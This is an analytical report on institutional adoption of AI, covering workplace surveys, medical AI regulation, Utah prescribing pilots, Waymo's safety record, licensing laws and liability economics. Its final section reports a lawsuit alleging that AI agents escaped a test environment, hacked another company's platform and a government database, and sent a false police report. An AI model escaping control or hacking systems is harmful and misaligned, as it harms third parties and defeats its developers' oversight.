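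So far, most companies have changed little. In a survey from winter 2025–26, 63 per cent of North Carolina businesses that use AI had made no operational changes to support it, according to the NC Department of Commerce. Among employees whose organisations have introduced AI, 65 per cent told Gallup that it had made them more productive, but only 14 per cent strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

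Bengio and colleagues estimated that 700 million people worldwide used AI weekly in early 2026, or about one person in twelve. That count includes people who use AI only at home.

### Use that employers don't report

At the end of 2025, about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI, but about 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Much of the difference arises because the first figure counts a two-person plumbing business the same as a national bank, and large firms are more likely to use AI. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, weighted firms by their number of employees, the adoption rate rose from 18 to 32 per cent. Employees using chatbots without their managers' knowledge may explain some of the rest.

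But some workers must still be using AI unofficially. If firms employing 32 per cent of workers report using AI, and 41 per cent of workers use it, then at least 9 per cent of workers use it at firms that don't report doing so. That is more than a fifth of AI users at work. The figure is rough because the surveys cover different people, and the Census Bureau's leaves out farms and government.

Some employers know that their staff use AI but don't count it as the business using it. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, from the NC Department of Commerce, reports that in the Census Bureau's survey, 22.6 per cent of firms said employees had used AI for work tasks and 17.9 per cent said the business had used it. The employee question covered six months and the business question two weeks, which could explain some of the difference. Britain's Office for National Statistics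 (ONS) found a wider gap in mid-2026, when 55 per cent of employed people used AI for work or education, compared with 35 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees. The ONS also cites a survey of senior executives in which 78 per cent of American firms used some form of AI, more than four times the Census Bureau's figure for the end of 2025.

Unofficial use limits how much a cautious employer can slow the spread of AI. A company that spends a year reviewing an AI product can't easily stop an accountant from using a free one on a phone. But the accountant can only get advice that way, and can't give the chatbot authority to sign the accounts. Unofficial use therefore makes slow adoption, the weak version of the forecast, look less likely, but it hardly affects the middle version.

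### Firms that see no use for it

Firms that don't use AI most often say they have no use for it. Among North Carolina businesses with no plans to use AI in the next six months, 63 per cent said it was "not applicable", according to the NC Department of Commerce. Lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security came next, at 22 per cent each. Thirteen per cent thought the technology wasn't mature enough, 7 per cent found it too expensive and 6 per cent lacked skilled staff.

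Cost and poor performance therefore seem to matter much less than lack of need. But "not applicable" is a vague answer. A roofing company might choose it after trying AI and finding that it couldn't help, or without ever having looked into it. A pharmacist who isn't allowed to let AI approve prescriptions might choose it too. Some firms probably haven't looked, since adoption tends to spread through personal contact. *From the firm- to the application-level* describes a study of more than 1.1 million German, Austrian and Swiss websites, in which AI spread among firms rather like an epidemic, through proximity and business networks.

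In Britain, 41 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees told the ONS that nothing had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI in the previous three months. The most common barrier was a lack of expertise. Cost affected 7 to 14 per cent of firms, depending on their size, and regulation came up less often. But the survey leaves out finance and insurance, public administration, and publicly provided health care and education, where much of the regulation is. A survey that included banks and hospitals might find that regulation is a much more common barrier.

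Firms that face no barriers to using AI don't necessarily use it much. Only 10 per cent of the British businesses that have adopted it say they use it extensively. Among American firms that use AI, 57 per cent use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

### Systems that organisations abandoned

Surveys of adoption miss the AI systems that organisations planned and then dropped. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) looked for these in a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, and found 91 cases from 2016 to 2025 in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. The paper also surveyed people who develop or manage AI. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned, and five more that had gone ahead although the respondents thought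 they shouldn't have. Most cases had several causes.

| Reason | Cases from the database (of 91) | Cases from practitioners (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or surveillance | 81 | 3 |
| Objections from users, experts or the public | 45 | 8 |
| Law and regulation | 37 | 1 |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 10 | 9 |
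| Lack of money, skills or computing | 4 | 9 |

In the database column, institutions and critics stop AI, while in the survey column it mostly fails because it is hard to build. This difference probably comes from how the cases were selected. The database collects public controversies, so ethical complaints are bound to dominate, and 77 of its 91 systems were already in use when their owners gave them up. A fraud detector that never worked rarely makes the news. The practitioners' cases include more failures of this kind, but there are only 17 of them, from people whom the researchers recruited through professional networks. Even if the sample were random, a single legal case among 17 would be compatible with a true share of more than a quarter.

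Organisations don't always give their real reasons for withdrawing an AI system. Critics attacked Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for spreading misinformation. When Stanford took the model down, a spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it.

Fewer than 5 per cent of the incidents in the database led to a system being permanently abandoned. Chappidi and Singh excluded many apparent cases because the system had come back into use. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, stopped analysing applicants' faces but kept the rest of its system. The database may have missed some withdrawals, but the low rate still counts against the prediction that scandals will drive AI out of use. However, most of these scandals were far smaller than the deadly accidents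 that Klee and the farm-animal essay describe.

### When the tool is available and people still don't use it

Organisations can buy an AI tool that their staff then ignore. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) studied this through 16 interviews with American practitioners and researchers, six in medicine, four each in journalism and the public sector, and two in law. Four things affected whether professionals used AI: their own experience, their opinion of the model, the consequences for themselves, and the likely effects on others, such as patients or employers.

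The most useful comparison is of how different professions search large collections of documents. Journalists, lawyers and public-sector workers often use AI for this, but doctors seldom use it to go through patients' histories. Fear of being sued can't be the whole explanation. One interviewee in medicine wouldn't want to follow an algorithm's advice "unless they're going to take the liability away", but lawyers can also get into serious trouble if they miss a document or leak a client's secrets, and they use these tools anyway. Lawyers had an established procedure for searching documents and saw that AI made it cheaper, whereas the doctors doubted that the models were safe or added much to their existing methods. The comparison is only suggestive, because it includes just two interviews in law.

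A different mix of problems holds back AI use at charities and similar organisations. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 technology leaders and specialists between March and May 2025, 11 of them from environmental organisations. Staff used tools such as ChatGPT for drafting and summaries, but larger projects tended to stall at the pilot stage. Approval and purchasing took so long that promising trials lost momentum. Many organisations couldn't match private-sector pay for AI engineers, and their data, which one director called "a nightmare", was scattered across incompatible systems.

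Most of the obstacles are a shortage of money and skills and slow administration, and a better model would fix only some of them. A few organisations also chose not to use AI. One wouldn't use it in recruitment because of concerns about bias and privacy, and another rejected ChatGPT because it wasn't open source. Performance mattered most in humanitarian work, where information is incomplete and a blind spot could mean missing people who need help.

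Yang, Öge and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Level Barriers to Generative AI Adoption Across Disciplines and Professional Roles*, surveyed 148 academics and 124 professional staff, such as administrators, at a British university in mid-2025. Respondents picked their three main barriers to using generative AI from a list of 11. Academics, especially those outside science and engineering, mostly chose ethical barriers, such as cheating and the loss of critical thinking. Professional staff were more likely to choose institutional barriers, such as unclear policy or lack of access to tools. But job and discipline explained only a few per cent of the variation in answers, and the respondents were volunteers, who may have had stronger views than their colleagues.

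When staff described the barriers in their own words, the largest group of comments, 21, rejected AI on principle. The next largest, 20, complained that the university allowed only Microsoft's Copilot. That restriction is clearly an institutional constraint, though a mild one, since staff could still use some AI. The usual explanations don't fit the 21 objections on principle, because the university hadn't forbidden AI, and making it cheaper or more accurate probably wouldn't change the objectors' minds.

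### Why software went first

In August 2026, 44 per cent of American employees in technology used AI every day, according to Gallup. Finance came next with 29 per cent, then professional services with 24. The other seven industries ranged from 8 to 17 per cent. Use by firms also varies by industry. More than 60 per cent of American computing and publishing firms use AI. In Britain, 58 per cent of information and communication businesses do, compared with 13 per cent of construction businesses.

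Two explanations seem plausible for software. Programmers don't usually need a licence, and no regulator has to approve a new website, so a team can start using AI right away. Code is also unusually easy to check. If a program crashes or fails its tests, the programmer finds out within minutes and can try again, and in most cases nobody is hurt. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in established firms, cites evidence that how much effort it takes to verify AI's output affects whether workers adopt it. One of Yu and Talwalkar's interviewees, who works in public health, gave spreadsheet formulas as an example of output that is easy to check, because a wrong one doesn't work.

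The three industries whose workers use AI most are software, finance and professional services, where people sit at computers and work with text, numbers or code. Light regulation doesn't seem to be the main reason for their lead, because banks and insurers are among the most heavily regulated firms in any economy, and professional services include licensed fields such as law and accounting. Construction is near the bottom, and the simplest explanation is that a chatbot can't do physical work. Software is far ahead of the other two leading industries, probably in part because its work is easy to check.

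Comparing countries makes it slightly more plausible that regulation limits AI use at work. In early 2026, 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, against 36 per cent in Britain and fewer in France, Germany and Italy, according to figures the ONS cites. *From the firm- to the application-level* notes that differences in workers, types of firm and management explain part of the gap between the United States and Europe. European rules might account for some of the rest, but so might language or many other things.

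A better test would compare people who do similar work under different rules. Programmers of computer games and flight-control software can use the same AI tools and run the same kinds of automatic tests, but only the flight-control programmers have to satisfy an aviation regulator. If both groups used AI equally often, the ease of checking code would better explain why software leads in AI use. If the flight-control programmers used it far less, regulation would look more important, though a company might be just as careful with software that could crash a plane even without a regulator.

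High use in finance and professional services also doesn't mean that AI makes the decisions there. Bonney and colleagues found that two thirds of American firms that use AI do so only to help people with their tasks, and that only about a tenth have used it to replace any task an employee used to do. An accountant who consults AI every day but still signs every set of accounts would count as a daily user in the surveys, whether the signature was a legal requirement, a habit or a sensible precaution.

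## Medicine, driving and licensed professions

Hospitals, robotaxi firms and companies offering AI legal services usually need permission before they deploy AI, unlike software teams. Medicine, driving and law are therefore a better test of how institutions respond once AI becomes good at a job.

### How an AI gets into a clinic

In the United States, software that diagnoses or treats disease generally counts as a medical device, and its maker needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. For most AI devices, makers use a route called 510(k), in which they show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new trial on patients. A new kind of product with low or moderate risk can go through the De Novo route, and makers of later products can cite it as a precedent. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires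 clinical trials.

In 2016, Congress exempted software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it doesn't analyse medical images and the professional can check the reasons behind its advice. A company can therefore often avoid FDA regulation by leaving the decision to a doctor. This gives companies a legal incentive to build AI that advises but doesn't act, as the middle version of the forecast predicts.

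But in 2018 the FDA authorised an AI to diagnose on its own. The program, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Staff in an ordinary clinic take the pictures, and the program either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year, without a specialist looking at the pictures first. In the trial behind the decision, of 900 patients at ten clinics, the program found about 87 per cent of the patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 per cent of the others. However, it looks for only one disease and can't treat anyone.

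This system suits a program with one fixed task. A general-purpose model will answer almost any medical question, and its developer may replace it within months. The FDA lets makers submit planned changes for approval in advance, which helps with updates but not with a product that has no fixed task.

Licensing is a second obstacle for an AI that prescribes. The FDA authorises products, but the states license people, and federal law requires prescriptions to come from a practitioner "licensed by law". In January 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let an AI count as such a practitioner if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared it. Utah has allowed AI prescribing without waiting for Congress. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules for a pilot but not federal ones. She asked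 whether Nolla Health's AI acne prescriber is a medical device, whether it needed FDA review, and whether an AI can lawfully prescribe at all.

### What success in a simulation leaves out

AI's ability in medicine appears to be far ahead of what it is allowed to do. In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, choose tests and argue before settling on an answer. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it named the right disease 83 per cent of the time. General physicians managed 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches and 22 per cent without them, according to the Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. On cases from American emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and the physicians scored 47 per cent.

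Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), is not close to running a hospital ward. The next step is a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish how the system would affect patients. The physicians in the comparison were generalists, whereas a real hospital would refer such cases to specialists or a team.

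A bigger problem is which patients the test includes. Journals publish cases in which something was wrong, while most people who see a doctor with a headache have nothing serious. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 people with headaches have a dangerous bleed, and that an AI catches 9 of them but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would send 209 people for urgent scans, and 200 of them would have no bleed. An AI could do this and still score very well on the journal's cases, because they include hardly any patients without a serious illness.

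An earlier study, published in *Science* in April 2026, came closer to medical practice. Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess gave an OpenAI model actual cases from an emergency department, and it matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). In one case it correctly suggested that a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, explained the symptoms. But doctors had already treated these patients, so the AI's answers couldn't affect their care. It also worked from notes by people who had decided what to ask and which tests to run.

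Epic's sepsis tool shows that medical software can test well and still perform poorly in hospitals. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The tool raised an alarm in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one alarm in eight was right. Warnings are most useful when doctors have missed something, but the tool relied partly on antibiotics that doctors had already ordered, and it identified only 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics promptly. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it without FDA clearance, so the approval system was, if anything, too loose in this case.

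None of this shows that MAI-DxO would fail in a hospital. It probably reasons far better than the sepsis tool, which was a simple statistical model. But regulators would have good reason to ask for results from real patients even if they weren't blamed more for harmful approvals than for harmful refusals.

### Utah's two prescribers

Utah's first prescribing pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and covers only renewals. Patients running out of a drug that a licensed prescriber chose can ask the AI for another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that 191 drugs are permitted, including psychiatric drugs and birth control. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long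 as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy protections. Utah didn't give the AI a medical licence. Physicians check the AI's work at first.

Doctors and pharmacists complained. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement late. A critic in Drug Topics (2026) noted that the AI, unlike a pharmacist, can't take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should need access to a patient's existing health records, and compared that requirement with what prescribers usually know when they renew a drug. That seems the right comparison, since a doctor who renews a prescription between appointments doesn't take the patient's blood pressure either.

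TechTarget reports that, in the state's results from the first five months, physicians agreed with the AI's recommendations in most cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an overall agreement rate mostly hides the errors that matter, which are approvals for patients who shouldn't have the drug. If doctors would approve 95 out of 100 renewal requests, a program that approved every request without reading it would agree with them 95 per cent of the time, but it would wrongly approve the other five. The pilot was still running seven months after it began.

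Nolla's acne pilot goes further because the AI chooses the first treatment, though only from plans that people have approved in advance. The AI bases its choice on photographs of the face and answers to set questions. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce. ASCO AI in Oncology reports Nolla's claim that clinicians have agreed with more than 96 per cent of the AI's recommendations.

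KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the AI is now prescribing for some patients. Physicians approve each prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, then review the AI's decisions daily until the 500th. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. As of early October 2026, the state's newer pilots for refills and pelvic floor therapy hadn't begun.

If the AI makes no serious mistake with its first 100 patients, Utah can be 95 per cent confident only that its rate of serious mistakes is below about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without a serious mistake, the limit falls to 0.6 per cent, or one patient in 167. That is probably good enough for an acne cream, where a serious mistake might be a bad rash or a missed allergy, but far too high for blood thinners. To show that fewer than one patient in 10,000 came to serious harm, Utah would need about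 30,000 patients without a single case. For dangerous drugs, a regulator would have to either copy the acne pilot's stages and guess, or run a much larger trial to get proper evidence. So far Utah has avoided this choice by starting with mild drugs and repeat prescriptions.

### How many miles prove a car safe

Driving has the same problem on a larger scale, because fatal crashes are rare. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used that rate to calculate how far a driverless car must be driven to show that it is safe.

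If the chance of a death in any one mile is p, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)^n. A car exactly as deadly as the average human driver has p = 0.0000000109. The test asks how far it would have to go before a spotless record became a 5 per cent fluke:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A company whose cars have driven about 275 million miles without a death can be 95 per cent confident that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, a company would need 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same cars about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe in this way before selling rides to the public. Companies would have to persuade regulators with other evidence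 first, and the cars would then drive those miles while carrying passengers.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, just short of the 275 million in the calculation. It hasn't passed the test, because those miles have to be free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the death still counts because the human death rate also includes crashes involving blameless drivers. With one death in the record, the same method requires 435 million miles, and with two it requires 578 million.

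The human death rate of 1.09 isn't quite the right benchmark either. National rates divide deaths by the miles all vehicles drive, while a robotaxi company's record divides the crashes its cars are in by those cars' miles alone. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, the first method counts one crash in 200 miles and the second counts one in 100. A fair benchmark would therefore be higher than 1.09, and testing robotaxis against it would require fewer miles. However, the national figure includes motorcyclists, who die far more often, and leaving them out would lower the benchmark. Waymo itself says it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

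Safety can be proven sooner if a car is much safer than a human driver. If Waymo's true death rate were a fifth of the human rate, it would expect about one death in 435 million miles, which would be just enough evidence that its cars are safer. At three million miles a week, it would cover the remaining distance in about a year. Proving safety therefore still takes a long time, but a big fleet doesn't need the centuries that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a small one.

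### Waymo's record so far

Injuries are already common enough to compare. Waymo reports 82 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or death. Waymo has an interest in this result, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, found a broadly similar one over about 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes.

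| Waymo compared with human drivers | Crashes with any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) | Crashes worth reporting to police, 2021–24 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |
| All areas studied | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |

The Austin result from IIHS is based on few miles. Waymo's own injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 crashes per million miles across cities, but its estimate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco is therefore largely due to how badly people drive there, or to how Waymo estimated the human rate. Waymo also raises the human figures because people don't report about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction would still be about 74 per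 cent.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists two other weaknesses in the IIHS study. Waymo wasn't driving on freeways at the time, and 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Robotaxis also often travel empty, so fewer people are in them to be hurt. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, according to Hubbard. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which any airbag deployed are also down by 82 per cent. That is a good answer to the point about empty cars, but it doesn't address the lack of freeway driving.

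Other companies have no comparable record. They have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. IIHS thinks the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Raw crash counts can also make a company's safety record look worse while it is improving. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reported that Waymo's crashes in the city tripled as its fleet grew, while its crash rate per mile fell.

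### Off the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a closed construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that another had tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere, though it still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

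The state restricted the cars on freeways, where the evidence of their safety was thinnest, and left them alone on surface streets. Waymo's published comparisons with human drivers cover only surface streets, because it hasn't driven enough freeway miles. The state had also tried a milder response first. After similar incidents in May, Waymo paused its freeway service, made corrections and gradually brought the service back from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

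Most of Waymo's business was unaffected. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 operating areas (Paoletto counts 15 cities). Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). California will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

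Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that beating human drivers won't be enough, and that a company that wants to expand has "gotta be magnitudes safer". He also doubts how much miles driven with older software reveal about new software. If regulators share his first view, they could keep changing the proof of safety they require. As the forecast predicts, institutions would then be holding back a car that was already saving lives. California has asked only that Waymo correct a specific fault, which is a standard the company can meet.

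A harsher case from 2023 is closer to the warning shot in Klee's forecast. In San Francisco, a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the accident. The accident ended Cruise's robotaxi business, which General Motors stopped funding the following year, but Waymo kept growing in the same city.

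Unions have had less success than regulators. In 2023 California's legislature passed a Teamsters-backed bill that would have required a trained human in every driverless heavy truck. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and he vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The governor's veto power worked in favor of driverless trucks because the union was the side that needed a new law.

### Work reserved for licensed people

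Some states have passed laws to keep AI out of therapy. In August 2025 Illinois reserved therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, to help with session records, but the AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy. The state's professional regulator can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. A Nevada law from the same year forbids companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000. Utah's law is milder and requires mental health chatbots to tell users that they aren't human.

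These laws mainly control what a company may sell as therapy. They are much less effective when someone talks to a general chatbot about a divorce, because the company hasn't offered therapy, the user won't complain, and the regulator will never hear of it. A licensing law can quite easily keep AI off an insurer's list of approved therapists, but it can't stop people from confiding in a chatbot privately. If chatbots replace some therapists anyway, it will probably happen through this kind of unlicensed use.

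The rules for legal advice are older. States forbid people without a licence to practise law, and in many of them it is a crime. Sometimes the threat of prosecution is enough to stop a product. In 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have an AI feed arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court, but dropped the idea after state bar officials warned its founder that he could go to jail. The Federal Trade Commission later took action against DoNotPay for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human one, and the company paid $193,000. A company whose AI really did match a lawyer would have a defence against that false-advertising charge, but not against the licensing rules, which apply however good the advice is.

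But licensing rules can also be loosened quickly. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people write wills and leases, was practising law without a licence. Within months the Texas legislature exempted software that clearly warns users it is no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court threw out the ban on the program. This happened even though lawyers are about as organised as any profession. The exemption was fairly modest, however. It let software help people do their own legal work, but not represent them in court.

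### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center adopted AI much faster than hospitals have, although a bad forecast can lead to deaths. It has used AI forecasts since June 2025, when Google DeepMind gave the centre's forecasters access to its experimental cyclone model. The forecasters already compared several conventional models before writing the official forecast, so the AI model gave them one more to compare. They still decide what to tell the public, and local officials remain responsible for deciding whom to evacuate.

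This was easy partly because the centre didn't need another agency's approval and nobody lost a licence or a job. Forecasters can also check a five-day forecast after five days, so a single busy season gives them hundreds of chances to compare a model with its rivals and with what the storm did. Checking a cancer treatment or a car's death rate takes much longer. A poor AI forecast also does limited damage, because an experienced person sees it next to the others and can ignore it.

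The centre is good evidence against the weak version of the forecast, because it is a cautious public body that took up AI within a season or so. It fits the middle version almost perfectly, since the AI may become the centre's best forecaster and still not be allowed to issue warnings. That restriction has little effect at present, because a forecaster needs only minutes to approve a good forecast and there are few storms at once. The pressure to remove people is far greater in taxis, where the driver's wages are a large part of the fare.

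### Permission in stages

Supporters of the middle version can point out that every permission here is narrow. IDx-DR looks for one disease, Doctronic renews prescriptions that someone else wrote, and Nolla handles mild acne for a year. Waymo lost freeway access over incidents in which nobody was hurt. On this view, institutions let AI act alone where little can go wrong, and they withdraw permission as soon as problems appear.

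Yet the middle version predicts that people will keep approving each high-consequence act, and neither the Utah acne pilot nor California's robotaxi rules work that way. The rules also don't behave like a regulatory ratchet, which would only tighten. Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, stopped in May, started again in July and stopped again in November. Under a ratchet, the cars wouldn't have come back in July. Officials seem to be adjusting permission as the evidence comes in, which slowly erodes the middle version if AI keeps improving.

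The rate of growth matters because driverless cars still account for a tiny share of driving. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, about 11,000 times as far as Waymo had driven in total by June 2026. The middle version would clearly be wrong if driverless cars reached a third of all driving by 2045. If they now cover 250 million miles a year, they would have to double their mileage about 12 times to get there, or once every year and a half. If they doubled only every 26 months, they would reach 3 per cent by 2045, and the middle version would be right. Waymo has recently grown faster than either rate, but it started in sunny cities with few competitors, and no fleet can keep doubling once it has to deal with snow, rural roads and a hostile state legislature.

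Prescribing could change faster, but the result would be harder to interpret because a large share of prescriptions continue a drug that the patient already takes. If other states copied the Doctronic pilot and dropped the initial checks, AI could be issuing a third of all prescriptions well before 2045 without ever having chosen a treatment for a seriously ill person. By that measure, the middle version would have failed, even though doctors would still be making nearly all the decisions that people worry about.

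## Lawsuits, liability and insurance

Before an AI starts work in medicine or driving, regulators usually decide whether to allow it. Courts mostly step in afterwards, when somebody claims that the AI did harm, and they can also hear cases about chatbots and other products that never needed approval. The farm-animal essay predicts that lawyers will take over after deadly AI accidents, but lawyers have already begun bringing cases.

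Litigation can limit AI in three ways. A judge can issue an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. Courts can award damages, which make a product more expensive to sell. And the chance of a large award can make firms and insurers hold back, even if nobody sues.

Most legal claims over injuries rest on negligence or product liability. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and injuring someone as a result. If a hospital's AI misses a tumour, the patient has to show that a careful hospital would have done better. Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes, often without proof that the seller was careless. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, so it is often unclear which rules apply to an AI.

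### Why a firm might reject a tool that makes fewer mistakes

Here is an example with invented figures. An AI tool that reads scans saves $20 a case. It makes a serious error once in 10,000 cases, and each error costs the firm running it $300,000 in compensation and legal fees. The expected liability is

$300,000 ÷ 10,000 = $30 a case

The firm would lose $10 a case, so it doesn't deploy the tool. If the developer halves the error rate, expected liability falls to $15 and the firm gains $5 a case, so it deploys the tool. The firm breaks even at one error in 15,000 cases.

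Suppose that doctors doing the same job make a serious error once in 5,000 cases. Over a million cases, the original tool would make 100 serious errors and the doctors 200, so rejecting the tool would harm 100 extra patients. A hospital that already pays for its doctors' mistakes would notice this, because the tool would cut its expected liability from $60 to $30 a case. But if a separate company runs the tool, that company takes on $30 million of claims per million cases and receives none of the $60 million that the doctors' insurers save.

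A contract could fix this by having the hospital or its insurer pass on some of the savings. Both sides would first have to agree on the error rates, but a hospital may not know how often its own doctors are wrong.

Liability also affects how firms use AI. Suppose a human reviewer costs $10 a case and catches four in five of the tool's errors.

| Serious errors by the tool | Gain per case without a reviewer | Gain per case with a reviewer |
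|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | –$10.00 | $4.00 |
| 1 in 20,000 | $5.00 | $7.00 |
| 1 in 40,000 | $12.50 | $8.50 |

At the two higher error rates the firm does best by keeping a person to check the AI, as the middle version of the forecast predicts. Once errors become rarer than about one in 24,000, the reviewer costs more than the mistakes they catch. A common test for negligence gives the same result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Here the reviewer costs $10 and prevents $24 of expected harm at the highest error rate, but only $6 at the lowest. Liability therefore supports the middle version only while AI keeps making expensive mistakes. After that, a firm that only feared damages would drop the reviewer,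 although a licensing law would still require a signature.

The example overstates the cost in one respect, because most patients injured by careless treatment never make a claim. But it also leaves out uncertainty, which raises the cost. If an insurer sees a one-in-ten chance that the improved tool's true error rate is ten times higher, the expected liability rises from $15 to 0.9 × $15 + 0.1 × $150 = $28.50, which is more than the tool saves. AI errors also tend to happen together. A thousand doctors make mostly unrelated mistakes, but a faulty update could cause the same mistake in a thousand hospitals on the same day, and insurers depend on their customers not all claiming at once.

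### The attempt to freeze the frontier

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, including the consumer advocacy organisation Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from building more capable AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) recounts how hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment in July and hacked another company's platform, which OpenAI discovered only days later. It also alleges that AI agents broke into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Much of the rest of the case relies on statements by the defendants' executives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for instance, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.

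The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. They list five practices that they consider unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
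- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

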